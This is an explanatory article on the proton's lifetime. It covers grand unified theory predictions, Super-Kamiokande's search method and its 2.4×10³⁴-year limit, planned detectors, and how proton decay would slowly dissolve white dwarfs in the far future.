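# The lower limit on the proton's lifetime and the computation possible in the far future

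## Why protons might decay, and the lifetimes that theories predict

Protons and neutrons make up the nuclei of all atoms. A free neutron decays after about fifteen minutes on average, but no one has ever observed a proton decay, and physicists treat protons as permanent for nearly every purpose. Many theories that go beyond established particle physics imply that protons do decay, but only after a very long time. Computers need energy to run and material to build them from, and ordinary matter can supply both. If that matter eventually decays, there may be a limit on the total computation the universe can support that no engineering could raise.

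Estimates of the total computation possible in the far future depend on the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off to erase one bit. At temperature T, this limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Astronomical waste is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the value lost while those resources go unused.

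Baryon number is the number of protons, neutrons and similar particles minus the number of their antiparticles. The proton is the lightest particle with a nonzero baryon number, so it can decay only if baryon number can change. Decay is random, and the mean lifetime, τ, is the time after which about 37% (1/e) of a large number of protons would be left. Physicists usually search for one decay mode, meaning one particular set of products, so they set a lower limit on the partial lifetime, τ/B, which is the mean lifetime divided by the fraction B of decays that yield those products.

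Randomness also makes such enormous lifetimes testable. If τ is 10³⁴ years, roughly one proton should decay each year among 10³⁴ protons, about the number in 30,000 tonnes of water. Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, put the partial lifetime for decay into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and a neutral pion, written p→e⁺π⁰, above 2.4×10³⁴ years.

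### Why baryon number has no protection

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, conserves baryon number in every process that anyone has observed. But this conservation law has a weaker theoretical basis than conservation of electric charge, which follows from a gauge symmetry, a principle on which the theory's forces rest. In *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation*, Takhistov (2026) calls baryon number an accidental symmetry, meaning that it was not built into the theory. It holds because the Standard Model contains only the simplest interactions that the known particles and the gauge symmetries permit, and none of these changes baryon number. More complicated interactions, such as those that undiscovered heavy particles would produce, can change it.

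Baryon number is not exactly conserved even within the Standard Model. Certain quantum processes of the weak force change baryon number and lepton number (the same kind of count for electrons, neutrinos and their relatives) together, by three units each. These processes were common in the hot early universe and are extremely rare now. Because they change baryon number three units at a time, they cannot destroy a lone proton.

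### The X boson and the lifetime formula

A grand unified theory treats the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as one force at very high energy. To do this, it groups quarks with leptons, and the unified force can turn members of a group into one another. A particle called the X boson changes quarks into leptons.

A proton contains two up quarks and one down quark. The two up quarks can merge into an X boson with electric charge 4/3, which then decays into a positron (charge 1) and a down antiquark (charge 1/3). The antiquark and the remaining down quark form a neutral pion. Electric charge is conserved, but baryon number falls from one to zero. Lepton number also falls by one, because a positron counts as −1, so baryon number minus lepton number (B−L) is unchanged.

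A proton has nowhere near enough energy to make a real X boson. The exchange happens only as a quantum fluctuation, and the heavier the X boson, the rarer the fluctuation. Its amplitude falls as 1/M_X², and the decay rate goes as the amplitude squared. That gives

τ ≈ M_X⁴ / (α² m_p⁵)

where M_X is the mass of the X boson, α the strength of the unified force and m_p the proton's mass, 0.938 GeV. (One GeV is a little more than the energy equivalent of a proton.) Take α = 1/40 and M_X = 10¹⁶ GeV. The right-hand side comes to 2.2×10⁶⁷ inverse GeV, an inverse GeV is 6.6×10⁻²⁵ seconds, and the lifetime is therefore about 1.5×10⁴³ seconds, or 5×10³⁵ years. An X boson ten times lighter shortens this by a factor of 10⁴, to 5×10³¹ years.

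This estimate is crude. Because τ depends on the fourth power of M_X, a factor of two in M_X becomes a factor of sixteen in τ. The formula also leaves out how likely the quarks are to meet inside the proton, how the interaction's strength changes between 10¹⁶ GeV and 1 GeV, and how quarks and leptons of different generations mix. (Matter particles come in three generations, each heavier than the last.) Published versions therefore differ. *Exploring the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Gauge Mediation* (2026) uses 10³⁵ years at 10¹⁶ GeV for α = 0.04, which becomes 2.6×10³⁵ years at α = 1/40, within a factor of two of the bare formula. *Proton Decay, Black Holes, and Large Extra Dimensions* (Adams, Kane and colleagues, 2000) quotes a version for theories without supersymmetry that gives only 10³⁴ years at the same mass. *Probing the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Anomaly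 Mediation* (2026) treats its conversion between mass and lifetime as a benchmark that the details of a model can shift, and Takhistov puts the spread between models at several orders of magnitude.

Because the proton's predicted lifetime scales as the fourth power of the X boson's mass, a large uncertainty in the lifetime corresponds to only a small uncertainty in the mass. In the gauge-mediation paper's normalization, the measured limit on p→e⁺π⁰ implies that the X boson is heavier than about 0.7×10¹⁶ GeV.

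### How the families of theories stand

The measured strengths of the three forces constrain M_X. These strengths change slowly with energy, and theorists can extrapolate them to higher energies to see where they meet. Allwicher, Dahab and colleagues (2026), in *The Yottascale at Tera-Z*, find that with only Standard Model particles the three strengths come closest near 10¹⁴ GeV, where they still differ by about 10%, the largest mismatch they accept as unification. At 10¹⁴ GeV the formula gives a proton lifetime of about 5×10²⁷ years. The measured lower limit is several million times longer, and the formula, though crude, is not inaccurate enough to explain that gap.

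Minimal SU(5), named for its symmetry group, is the simplest grand unified theory. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed it in 1974. It predicts that protons decay mainly into a positron and a neutral pion (p→e⁺π⁰), and experiments have excluded the theory. Versions with extra particles can survive, because those particles change the energy at which the strengths of the forces meet. *Exploring flavour space of an economical SU(5) GUT* (2024) uses an energy scale of 2×10¹⁵ GeV. For decay into an antimuon and a neutral pion, it obtains a partial lifetime of 6.6×10³⁴ years divided by a factor that depends on how the quarks mix. As that factor goes to zero, the partial lifetime grows without limit.

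Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier superpartner, can also move the meeting point. With superpartners of 7.5 to 100 TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV), Allwicher and colleagues find that the forces meet at 3.6 to 8×10¹⁵ GeV, and much more accurately than they do without superpartners. The higher meeting point makes the X boson heavier, which slows p→e⁺π⁰ enough, or nearly enough, for it to have escaped detection. But supersymmetric SU(5) also opens a second route to decay. In this theory the Higgs boson has a very heavy counterpart, the colour-triplet Higgs, which is subject to the strong force. Exchange of the triplet's superpartner converts quarks into leptons. This route favours p→ν̄K⁺, decay into an antineutrino and a kaon, because the triplet couples more strongly to heavier generations and the strange antiquark in a kaon is the heaviest antiquark that a proton has the energy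 to produce.

The rate scales differently here. The triplet exchange first yields superpartners, and these must trade a further superpartner before ordinary particles come out. One power of the enormous mass in the amplitude therefore gives way to a power of the much smaller superpartner mass m_S, so that τ grows as M_Hc² × m_S², with M_Hc the mass of the triplet, instead of M_X⁴. Allwicher and colleagues put numbers on this for superpartners of roughly equal mass:

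τ(p→ν̄K⁺) ≈ 6.6×10³³ years × 1.55×10⁻⁴ × (M_Hc / 10¹⁵ GeV)² × (m_S / 1,000 TeV)²

To satisfy Super-Kamiokande's limit, the leading one for this mode, the triplet would have to weigh 8×10¹⁸ GeV if the superpartners are at 10 TeV. That is above the energy at which gravity becomes strong and the calculation is no longer valid. If the superpartners are at 1,000 TeV, a triplet mass of 8×10¹⁶ GeV is enough.

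Two 2026 publications appear to disagree about whether supersymmetric SU(5) is still viable. Super-Kamiokande's *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) lists minimal supersymmetric SU(5) among the excluded theories, while the review *50 Years of SUSY and SUGRA, circa 1974-2024, and Future Prospects* (2026) describes supersymmetric SU(5) as consistent with the limits. Much of the difference depends on how heavy the superpartners are allowed to be. The minimal theory fails if their masses are near 1 TeV, where physicists first hoped to find them. In one scan by the software described in *A Tool-Grounded AI Agent for Gauge Coupling Unification and Proton Decay* (2026), the partners of the quarks had to reach about 340 TeV before the decay p→ν̄K⁺ became slow enough to satisfy the experimental limit.

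The minimal version may fail even if the superpartners are very heavy. The three measured force strengths determine the triplet's mass, which depends on them exponentially. In the formula that Allwicher and colleagues use, shifting the inverse strength of the strong force at the unification energy by one unit changes the mass by a factor of almost 190. Their calculation at the usual precision, two loops, allows superpartners near 1,000 TeV. At three loops, the triplet gets lighter as the superpartners get heavier, and no superpartner mass is allowed. They do not declare the model excluded, because nobody has yet computed one set of corrections at the unification scale. Those corrections would have to be unexpectedly large to reverse the result.

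Supersymmetric SU(5) can also avoid conflict with the experimental limits by giving up minimality. *Planck-Scale Effects on Nucleon Decay in Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* (Ellis, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds interactions that quantum gravity might generate, which can weaken the triplet's couplings to ordinary matter. In one example, with most superpartners between 20 and 30 TeV, the most important couplings have to shrink to between 3% and 10% of their normal size. Nothing forbids this, and the right choices can make p→ν̄K⁺ arbitrarily slow, but the couplings have to be tuned. Supersymmetric SU(5) models as a family seem to be under pressure from the limits, and the pressure on the minimal model is severe.

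SO(10) is a larger theory that contains SU(5) and fits a whole generation of matter, including a right-handed neutrino, into one group. Current limits on proton decay constrain its simplest versions but do not rule it out. SO(10) does not need supersymmetry, and its symmetry can break in two steps. *Grand Unified Origin of Enhanced Scalar Couplings* (2026) describes a version with an intermediate step at 10¹¹ to 10¹² GeV in which the forces unify between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ GeV. By the formula above, the limit on p→e⁺π⁰ rules out the bottom of that range but allows the upper part. In the minimal supersymmetric version, *Updated analysis of minimal supersymmetric SO(10) with a universal soft spectrum* (2026) finds that proton decay sets a lower limit on the triplet's mass and unification sets an upper one. The tension between them disappears only when the superpartners' common mass parameter exceeds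 about 22 TeV.

Experiments have barely constrained flipped SU(5), which assigns the known particles to the SU(5) groups differently. According to *Leptogenesis in Realistic Flipped SU(5)* (2024), the proton lives so long in this theory that the next generation of detectors could see no decays without ruling it out. The theory would be easier to recognize if detectors did see decays, because flipped models predict a larger share of decays into an antimuon and a pion than most models do. *Baryogenesis through leptogenesis in the minimal flipped SU(5) with radiative seesaw* (2025) finds that this share is at most 30% in the minimal model when the model also explains why the universe contains more matter than antimatter.

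### How long could a proton last?

Some theories set an upper limit on the proton's lifetime. *Upper Bound of Proton Lifetime in Product-Group Unification* derives a limit of 6.0×10³³ years for p→e⁺π⁰ in one model and 5.3×10³⁵ years in a related model. The measured lower limit is now four times the first figure, which rules out the first model but not the second. For a realistic SU(5) theory without supersymmetry, the review *Proton stability in grand unified theories, in strings, and in branes* gives a maximum of 1.4×10³⁶ years.

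In *How Long Could We Live?*, Dorsner and Fileviez Pérez looked for the longest proton lifetime that any grand unified theory with the three known generations of matter could allow. A theorist can choose symmetries or couplings that remove every route to decay, including the colour-triplet one, except the exchange of X-type bosons. Mixing can weaken that route too, since the boson may mostly link the proton's quarks to particles of the heavier generations, and a proton is too light to decay into most of those. Such mixing removes the decay altogether in flipped SU(5), but it cannot do so in ordinary SU(5), because quarks of the first and third generations are known to mix a little. The size of that mixing is 0.0037, and the rate depends on its square, so about one part in 70,000 of the unsuppressed rate always remains.

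Their upper limit on the proton's lifetime is 1.5×10³⁹ years × (M_X/10¹⁶ GeV)⁴/α² if neutrinos are their own antiparticles, and 7.1×10³⁶ years times the same factor if they are not. For α = 1/40 and M_X = 10¹⁶ GeV, these limits are 2.4×10⁴² and 1.1×10⁴⁰ years. Dorsner and Fileviez Pérez note that newer calculations of the proton's interior might lower both by a factor of ten. Even after that reduction, the limits are thousands of times or more above the naive estimate of 5×10³⁵ years, and no foreseeable detector could reach them. They are also a poor guide to the likely lifetime, because there is no known reason to expect the mixing pattern that most suppresses decay.

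Gravity may make protons decay before they reach the ceiling on their lifetime. In a common picture of quantum gravity, the brief fluctuations that fill the vacuum include tiny "virtual" black holes. Adams and colleagues estimate how long a proton would survive them. The chance that two of its quarks lie within one Planck length (10⁻³³ cm) of each other is about 10⁻⁵⁷ in each crossing time, the 10⁻³¹ years that a quark needs to cross the proton. The chance that a virtual black hole is there to swallow them adds another factor of 10⁻¹⁹. The hole then evaporates into light particles, often an antiquark and a lepton, with the same total energy, charge and angular momentum. Dividing the crossing time by the combined probability of 10⁻⁷⁶ gives a lifetime of about 10⁴⁵ years. The X-boson formula gives nearly the same figure if M_X is set to the Planck mass, 10¹⁹ GeV, and α to one.

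Black holes probably don't conserve baryon number. Electric charge that falls into a black hole leaves a field outside it, from which the total charge can be measured, but baryon number leaves no such field. Adams and colleagues imagine a star of 10⁵⁷ protons and neutrons collapsing into a black hole. For nearly all its life the hole is too cold to emit anything but photons, gravitons and neutrinos, and it becomes hot enough to emit protons only after its mass has fallen by twenty orders of magnitude. To conserve baryon number, the remnant would have to contain 10²⁰ times as much of it per unit of mass as a proton does. Because of arguments like this, many theorists think that quantum gravity permits no exact global symmetry, meaning no exact conservation law without a corresponding gauge symmetry.

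The estimate of 10⁴⁵ years is less certain than the general argument. *A Black Hole Conjecture and Rare Decays* repeats the estimate but cautions that physicists do not understand virtual black holes well. Takhistov describes the effect more generally: gravity adds interactions that violate baryon number, and their coefficients are unknown. A small coefficient would mean a longer proton lifetime.

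This argument does not apply to gauge symmetries, so one of them could keep the proton stable. Gauging B−L is the most popular option, but it is not enough, since p→e⁺π⁰ leaves B−L unchanged. Gauging baryon number is possible but requires new particles to keep the theory consistent. Another option is a discrete gauge symmetry, a remnant of a gauge symmetry that lets baryon number change only in certain steps. Adams and colleagues regard these constructions as contrived. One example, a threefold "generalized baryon parity", has no room for right-handed neutrinos unless one adds more matter. Extra dimensions could also protect the proton. If quarks and leptons sit at separate places in them, their overlap, and therefore the decay rate, can be exponentially small.

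Adams and colleagues also object that the universe contains more matter than antimatter, so baryon number must have changed at some point. This is evidence against absolute conservation, but it does not require protons to decay. In leptogenesis, a scenario Takhistov reviews, heavy neutrinos decay in the early universe and leave an excess of leptons, and the Standard Model's weak-force processes convert part of that excess into baryons. These processes change baryon number in steps of three, which a threefold symmetry would permit.

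If a symmetry forbids baryon number from changing by one but allows it to change by two, protons and neutrons can still disappear in pairs. With the ordinary Planck mass, the scaling formula that Adams and colleagues give for such decays yields a lifetime of about 10¹²¹ years, or about 10¹⁹⁷ years if baryon number changes by three. The particles must be close together for either process, as they are in a nucleus or a neutron star, so a lone proton in empty space could not decay in these ways.

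## How Super-Kamiokande sets the lower limit

Super-Kamiokande is a cylindrical steel tank, 39.3 m across and 41.4 m high, that holds 50,000 tonnes of very pure water about 1,000 m below the peak of a mountain in Gifu Prefecture, Japan. More than 11,000 photomultiplier tubes, which are light sensors half a metre wide, line the inner part of the tank and face inward. The mountain stops most muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Smaller tubes in an outer shell of water about 2 m thick detect the muons that come in from the rock.

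A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does gives off a faint cone of Cherenkov light, which forms a ring on the wall of the tank. The arrival times of the light show where the particle started, and the brightness of the ring gives its energy. The edge of the ring helps to identify the particle. A muon leaves a sharp edge, while electrons, positrons and gamma rays set off showers of particles whose overlapping rings blur the edge.

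If a proton at rest decays into a positron and a neutral pion, the two fly apart in opposite directions with 459 MeV/c each (1 MeV is a thousandth of a GeV), because the total momentum must stay zero. The pion turns almost at once into two gamma rays. The tubes should therefore register one blurred ring on one side of the tank and two on the other, with a total energy of 938 MeV, the rest energy of one proton. This mode is unusually easy to recognize because no energy escapes undetected.

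### Selecting the events

Takenaka and colleagues searched the data from April 1996 to May 2018 for this pattern. To count as a candidate, an event had to pass eight tests:

1. All the light comes from the inner detector, and the event starts at least 1 m from its wall.
2. There are two or three rings. Two are enough because one of the pion's gamma rays may be too faint to detect, or its ring may overlap another.
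3. Every ring has the blurred edge of an electron, positron or gamma ray.
4. No delayed electron follows, since that would point to a muon.
5. If there are three rings, two of them combine to a mass between 85 and 185 MeV. (The pion's mass is 135 MeV.)
6. All the rings together give a mass between 800 and 1,050 MeV.
7. The total momentum is below 250 MeV/c.
8. There is no sign of a free neutron. This test applies only to data from 2008 onward, when new electronics made it possible to detect the weak gamma ray that hydrogen emits after capturing a neutron.

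Atmospheric neutrinos are the main source of events that resemble proton decay. Cosmic rays produce them in the air, and rock does not block them. A neutrino of 1 to 3 GeV can strike a nucleus in the water and create an electron or positron together with a pion, the same kinds of particle the search looks for. Reactions that create a single pion this way make up about 63% of the expected background. Most of these reactions fail the momentum test, because the neutrino brings in momentum that the products must carry away. Neutrino reactions also tend to release neutrons, whereas fewer than 10% of proton decays in oxygen would do so.

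Takenaka and colleagues simulated 2,000 years of neutrino events to find out how many would be mistaken for proton decays. Without the neutron test, the simulation gives 1.83 background events per 1,000 kiloton-years. Measurements from a one-kiloton water detector in K2K, a Japanese experiment with an artificial neutrino beam, had implied 1.63, and the difference is well within the measurement's uncertainty.

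Hydrogen gives the cleanest signal. A water molecule contains ten protons, two as hydrogen nuclei and eight inside oxygen. A hydrogen nucleus is practically at rest, and nothing around it disturbs the decay products. A proton in oxygen is already moving, so its decay products have some net momentum, and its binding energy lowers their total mass. The nucleus may also absorb the pion, deflect it or turn it into a charged one, and in roughly a tenth of decays a neighbouring proton or neutron would take part in the decay.

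Takenaka and colleagues divided the accepted events at a total momentum of 100 MeV/c. Most decays below that momentum would come from hydrogen, and the expected background there is at most a few hundredths of an event over the 22 years. Hydrogen holds only a fifth of the protons, but this low-momentum region accounts for about half of the search's total efficiency. Two or three events there would be very hard to explain as neutrino interactions.

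### From zero events to a lifetime

A search uses only part of the water, called the fiducial volume. Earlier searches stayed 2 m from the wall, which left 22.5 kilotons. Near the wall, particles escape more easily, their light reaches fewer tubes, and the tail end of a cosmic-ray muon can be mistaken for an event that began inside. With better reconstruction and stricter vetoes, Takenaka and colleagues could move the boundary to 1 m and use 27.2 kilotons. They scanned events by eye and found that non-neutrino background was 0.5% as common as neutrino events in the added layer. The figure was 2% in the next half metre, so they did not extend the volume further. The added water is less useful than the rest because a decay there would pass all the tests 25.8% of the time, compared with 39.8% nearer the centre.

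The exposure (the mass of water observed multiplied by the observation time) was 450 kiloton-years. The expected background was 0.59 events, and the search found no candidates. This is unsurprising, because background at that level produces zero events 55% of the time.

The limit then follows from a short calculation:

τ/B > (protons per kiloton × exposure × efficiency) / (number of detected decays that the data still allow)

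Eighteen grams of water contain 6.02×10²³ molecules with ten protons each, so a kiloton contains 3.34×10³² protons. Averaged over the old and new parts of the fiducial volume, the efficiency is about 37%. The last number is 2.3, and the result is

τ/B > 3.34×10³² × 450 × 0.37 / 2.3 ≈ 2.4×10³⁴ years

The 2.3 comes from the randomness of decay. If a search should detect μ decays on average, the chance that it detects none is e^(−μ), which falls to 10% when μ = ln 10, or 2.30. The limit is the lifetime that gives this μ. Any shorter lifetime would make μ larger and the chance of an empty result less than 10%, which is what "at 90% confidence" means. The calculation leaves out the background because it lowers the chance of an empty result by the same factor whatever the proton's lifetime.

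The published calculation treats four running periods and the two momentum regions separately, and allows for efficiency uncertainties of about 9% in the low-momentum region and 16% in the high-momentum region. It gives the same lower limit of 2.4×10³⁴ years.

The evidence against a given lifetime weakens gradually as the lifetime gets longer, with no sharp cutoff at the limit. If the partial lifetime were 10³⁴ years, Super-Kamiokande should have detected between five and six decays on average, and the chance of detecting none would be about 0.4%. If it were 5×10³⁴ years, the detector should have recorded about one, and detecting none would be quite ordinary.

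Takenaka and colleagues also searched for decay into an antimuon and a neutral pion (p→μ⁺π⁰). They found one candidate, with an expected background of 0.94 events. One candidate allows about three decays instead of 2.3, and the efficiency is slightly lower, so the limit for this mode is 1.6×10³⁴ years.

### How the limit has risen

Reines, Cowan and Goldhaber made the first direct search for proton decay in 1954. According to Takhistov, they looked for unexplained releases of energy in large scintillators, materials that flash when a charged particle crosses them, and concluded that the proton's lifetime was above roughly 10²² years. Goldhaber had already pointed out that if protons decayed much faster than that, the radiation from ordinary matter would have visible biological effects.

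Larger underground detectors followed, some using iron and others water. The most successful water detectors of the 1980s, IMB in the United States and Super-Kamiokande's predecessor Kamiokande, raised the limit on p→e⁺π⁰ to several times 10³² years. A few early experiments reported possible decays, but none held up with more data and better control of the background.

Super-Kamiokande raised the limit to 1.6×10³³ years in 1998, 8.2×10³³ in 2009, 1.6×10³⁴ in 2016 and 2.4×10³⁴ in 2020. The last increase was by a factor of 1.5, almost the same as the growth in exposure, from 306 to 450 kiloton-years. In November 2001 a chain reaction of implosions destroyed more than half of the photomultiplier tubes, and the detector ran with about half its normal coverage until 2005. This did little harm to the search for p→e⁺π⁰, whose efficiency fell from 38% to 36%.

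The 2020 figure is still the standard one. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles particle measurements, repeats it in its 2026 listing (Takahashi, 2026). That edition includes results up to 15 January, according to Takahashi's *Summary Tables*. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, April 2026) still referred to the 2020 search as the latest published analysis of its decay mode. The NuFact 2026 talk *New Results from Super-Kamiokande* (2026) announces new atmospheric, supernova and solar analyses.

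Super-Kamiokande ran with pure water again in 2019 and 2020, and since July 2020 its water has contained gadolinium, which makes free neutrons easier to detect. The completed running periods after 2018 would add about 107 kiloton-years of data at the enlarged fiducial mass. If those data contained no candidate events, the limit would rise to about 3×10³⁴ years, not counting the period that began in 2023.

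### Searches in other modes

Nobody knows which decay mode dominates, if protons decay at all, so Super-Kamiokande's physicists have looked for many. Decays that produce two neutral pions could be about as common as those that produce one, according to a theoretical study that assumes no particular grand unified theory, so Abe and colleagues searched for them. They found one candidate with a positron, where they expected 0.49 background events, and one with an antimuon, where they expected 0.90. Their limits are more than ten times higher than the previous ones, from IMB.

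Other decay modes would leave less evidence in the detector. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* covers decays into a positron or antimuon and an unknown, massless, invisible particle X. Only one ring would appear, so researchers could not check that the total mass and momentum match those of a proton. *Search for nucleon decay via p → νπ+ and n → νπ0* (Jung, Abe and colleagues, 2025) covers decays into a pion and a neutrino, which would also escape undetected.

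The table lists these limits, all at 90% confidence, with four others for comparison.

| Decay mode | Partial lifetime exceeds (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| p→e⁺e⁺e⁻ | 3.4×10³⁴ | Takahashi |
| p→e⁺π⁰ | 2.4×10³⁴ | Takenaka and colleagues |
| p→μ⁺π⁰ | 1.6×10³⁴ | Takenaka and colleagues |
| p→e⁺π⁰π⁰ | 7.2×10³³ | Abe and colleagues |
| p→ν̄K⁺ | 5.9×10³³ | Takahashi |
| p→μ⁺π⁰π⁰ | 4.5×10³³ | Abe and colleagues |
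| p→e⁺X | 1.7×10³³ | *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* |
| n→νπ⁰ (neutron) | 1.4×10³³ | Jung and colleagues |
| p→μ⁺X | 6.1×10³² | *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* |
| p→νπ⁺ | 3.5×10³² | Jung and colleagues |

The highest limit is for a decay into three charged leptons. Oxygen nuclei absorb pions but let electrons and positrons escape, so fewer of these decays would go unrecognized. At the other end of the table, the limit on p→νπ⁺ fell below the 3.9×10³² years reported in 2014, although the exposure had nearly tripled. Where the background is substantial, a limit depends on chance fluctuations and on how well physicists understand that background, and Jung and colleagues allowed for more sources of uncertainty than the 2014 search did.

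### What the limit leaves open

The limit of 2.4×10³⁴ years applies to τ/B, the proton's mean lifetime divided by the fraction of its decays that produce a positron and a neutral pion. The mean lifetime must therefore exceed 1.2×10³⁴ years if that fraction is one half, but only 2.4×10³¹ years if it is one in a thousand.

Decay rates add up, so limits on several modes can be combined. If protons could decay only through p→e⁺π⁰, p→μ⁺π⁰ and p→ν̄K⁺, the limits in the table would together put the mean lifetime above about 3.7×10³³ years. This figure is reasonable if the usual grand unified theories are right, because modes like these dominate in them. But Takhistov warns that a symmetry could suppress the familiar modes and leave others open, including decays into particles that no detector can register.

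Searches for invisible decays rely on the nucleus the proton leaves behind. A proton that vanishes from an oxygen nucleus leaves nitrogen-15, often in an excited state that decays by emitting a gamma ray of a few MeV. The Particle Data Group's *p Mean Life* lists the best limit from this method as 9.6×10²⁹ years, set in 2022 by SNO+, a detector in a Canadian mine. That is 25,000 times weaker than the limit on p→e⁺π⁰. At a lifetime of 10³⁰ years, about 7,500 protons would disappear every year from the central 22.5 kilotons of Super-Kamiokande without producing a Cherenkov ring.

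Some older methods assume even less about the decay products. A tellurium-130 nucleus that loses a proton or neutron ends up as xenon-129, whatever the lost particle turned into, and the xenon can build up in ore over geological time. A 1977 analysis of ancient tellurium ore put the lifetime above 1.6×10²⁵ years. However, xenon can leak out of the ore, and other processes can also produce xenon-129.

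A lower limit on the proton's total lifetime depends on an assumption about how protons decay, and it can range from about 10³⁴ years down to 10³⁰ or less. The weaker limits do not make a lifetime near 10³⁰ years likely, because theorists have to add special ingredients to get a proton that decays only invisibly.

Decays that involve two or more protons or neutrons at once have separate limits. For pairs that turn into mesons (particles such as pions and kaons), Takhistov gives limits of about 10³² years or more. For three protons or neutrons disappearing together, experiments with germanium have set limits of more than 10²⁵ years.

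No search has yet produced an estimate of the proton's lifetime. The data are consistent with a lifetime of 10³⁵ years, with the 10⁴⁵ years estimated for decay through virtual black holes, and with a proton that never decays.

### The next detectors

Hyper-Kamiokande, a larger water detector in Japan, should extend the search for p→e⁺π⁰ the furthest. According to Jenkins, a physicist at the University of Liverpool, it will hold 258 kilotons of water, about 187 of them fiducial, and have 20,000 large photomultiplier tubes in its inner detector. *DSNB at Water Cherenkov Detectors* (Rogly, 2025) gives its start date as 2028.

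With 187 kilotons, Hyper-Kamiokande would need less than two and a half years to match the exposure behind the current limit. If it ran for ten years at Super-Kamiokande's efficiency and found no candidates, the limit would be about 10³⁵ years. Finding none is unlikely, because about two neutrino events would pass the selection in that time at the background rate Super-Kamiokande has had since 2008. A simple count would then give a limit of about 6×10³⁴ years, and analyzing the low-momentum region separately would recover part of the difference. Even a limit of 10³⁵ years, about four times the current one, would raise the lower limit on the X boson's mass by only about 40%, because the proton's lifetime scales as the fourth power of that mass.

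The decay p→ν̄K⁺, which supersymmetric theories favour, is hard to detect in water. The kaon would have a momentum of 339 MeV/c, but it needs about 550 MeV/c to give off Cherenkov light in water. Super-Kamiokande can therefore detect only what comes afterwards, such as the muon from the kaon's decay. Two other kinds of detector can register the kaon directly.

JUNO, in southern China, began taking data in August 2025. It contains 20 kilotons of liquid scintillator, in which even slow particles produce light. The scintillator has slightly less mass than Super-Kamiokande's original fiducial volume, so any advantage has to come from recognizing a larger share of the decays. DUNE, under construction in South Dakota, will use liquid argon. Charged particles knock electrons loose in the argon, and the detector collects them to form a three-dimensional image of each track. A kaon would leave a short,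 dense track followed by the tracks of its decay products. Neutrinos are much less likely to produce this pattern than to produce a single delayed muon.

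## What happens to stars and planets if protons decay, and if they do not

Even the shortest proton lifetime that the searches allow, about 10³⁰ years for decay into invisible particles, is nearly 10²⁰ times the present age of the universe. The stars will burn out long before then. In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin (1996) worked out what would be left and how proton decay would destroy it.

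Cosmological decades, written η, express time as t = 10^η years, so each increase of one in η is a tenfold increase in time. The universe is now at about η = 10. The smallest stars burn for about 10¹³ years, and by η = 14 galaxies have run out of gas to make new stars. After about 10¹⁵ years, passing stars pull a planet orbiting at the Earth's distance away from its star. By η = 19 or 20, encounters between stars have thrown most stars out of their galaxies, while between 1% and 10% end up in the central black hole.

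Nearly all the ejected objects are white dwarfs or brown dwarfs. A white dwarf is the Earth-sized core that a star like the Sun leaves behind, and a brown dwarf is an object too light to burn hydrogen. White dwarfs make up 55% of the remnants by number and 88% by mass. About one remnant in 400 is a neutron star, the much denser core of a heavier star. Adams and Laughlin call the period from η = 15 to η = 37 the degenerate era, after the degeneracy pressure that supports these objects. This pressure arises because quantum mechanics forbids two electrons (or two neutrons) from occupying the same state, so the particles resist compression even at absolute zero.

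The era ends at η = 37 because Adams and Laughlin assume a proton lifetime of 10³⁷ years. They calculate this for an X boson with a mass of 10¹⁶ GeV, and they allow for how rarely the quarks inside a proton meet, which makes the lifetime about twenty times longer than the bare formula gives. They chose the value "for the sake of definiteness", not as a prediction. It lies between the experimental lower limit at the time, 10³² years, and the 10⁴⁹ years that an X boson as heavy as the Planck mass would give.

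### How a white dwarf decays

If a proton in a carbon white dwarf with the mass of the Sun decays into a positron and a neutral pion, the positron annihilates with an electron almost immediately. The annihilation and the pion's decay each produce two gamma rays. These four gamma rays, of about 235 MeV each, heat the star, and the energy takes about 100,000 years to diffuse to the surface. Other decay modes also produce neutrinos, which escape immediately. Adams and Laughlin estimate that neutrinos carry off about a third of the energy, though the fraction depends on the theory.

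The power depends only on the star's mass M and the proton's lifetime. If the star contains N protons and neutrons, and neutrons in nuclei decay about as fast as protons, there are N/τ decays per unit of time. Each releases the rest energy of one particle, so

L ≈ Mc²/τ

A star with the Sun's mass has a mass-energy of 1.8×10⁴⁷ joules. If the proton lifetime is 10³⁷ years, or 3.2×10⁴⁴ seconds, proton decay in the star releases about 570 W. About 380 W remains after neutrino losses, in agreement with the 400 W that Adams and Laughlin quote, and keeps the star's surface at 0.06 K. If the lifetime were 2.4×10³⁴ years, the same star would produce about 240 kW, or 160 kW after neutrino losses. Because temperature varies as the fourth root of power, the surface would reach only about 0.27 K.

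The star's composition changes as it decays. A carbon nucleus that loses a proton or neutron becomes a lighter nucleus, and each decay also leads, on average, to one gamma ray knocking a particle out of some other nucleus. Another nucleus soon absorbs the freed particle. In Adams and Laughlin's simulation, the star is mostly helium for a long time, then becomes mostly hydrogen once it has lost about 60% of its mass. The star's high density allows slow fusion even in the cold, and this keeps some helium in the star until its mass falls to about 1% of the Sun's.

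The white dwarf also swells as it loses mass. Its radius varies as M^(−1/3), because weaker gravity compresses the electrons less, so a star that has lost seven eighths of its mass is twice as wide as before. It keeps swelling until its mass falls to about a thousandth of the Sun's, roughly the mass of Jupiter. The ordinary forces between atoms then replace degeneracy pressure in supporting the object, which is now a ball of hydrogen about as large and dense as Jupiter. As it loses more mass, it shrinks at constant density.

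Adams and Laughlin stop calling the object a star when it becomes transparent to its own thermal radiation. They estimate that this happens at about 10²⁴ grams, the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, but stress that the figure is very approximate. At that mass, about 2,000 protons decay each second, releasing less than a millionth of a watt in total. Decay has reduced the object's mass by a factor of two billion by this point, which takes ln(2×10⁹), or about 21, proton lifetimes.

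### Neutron stars, planets and what remains

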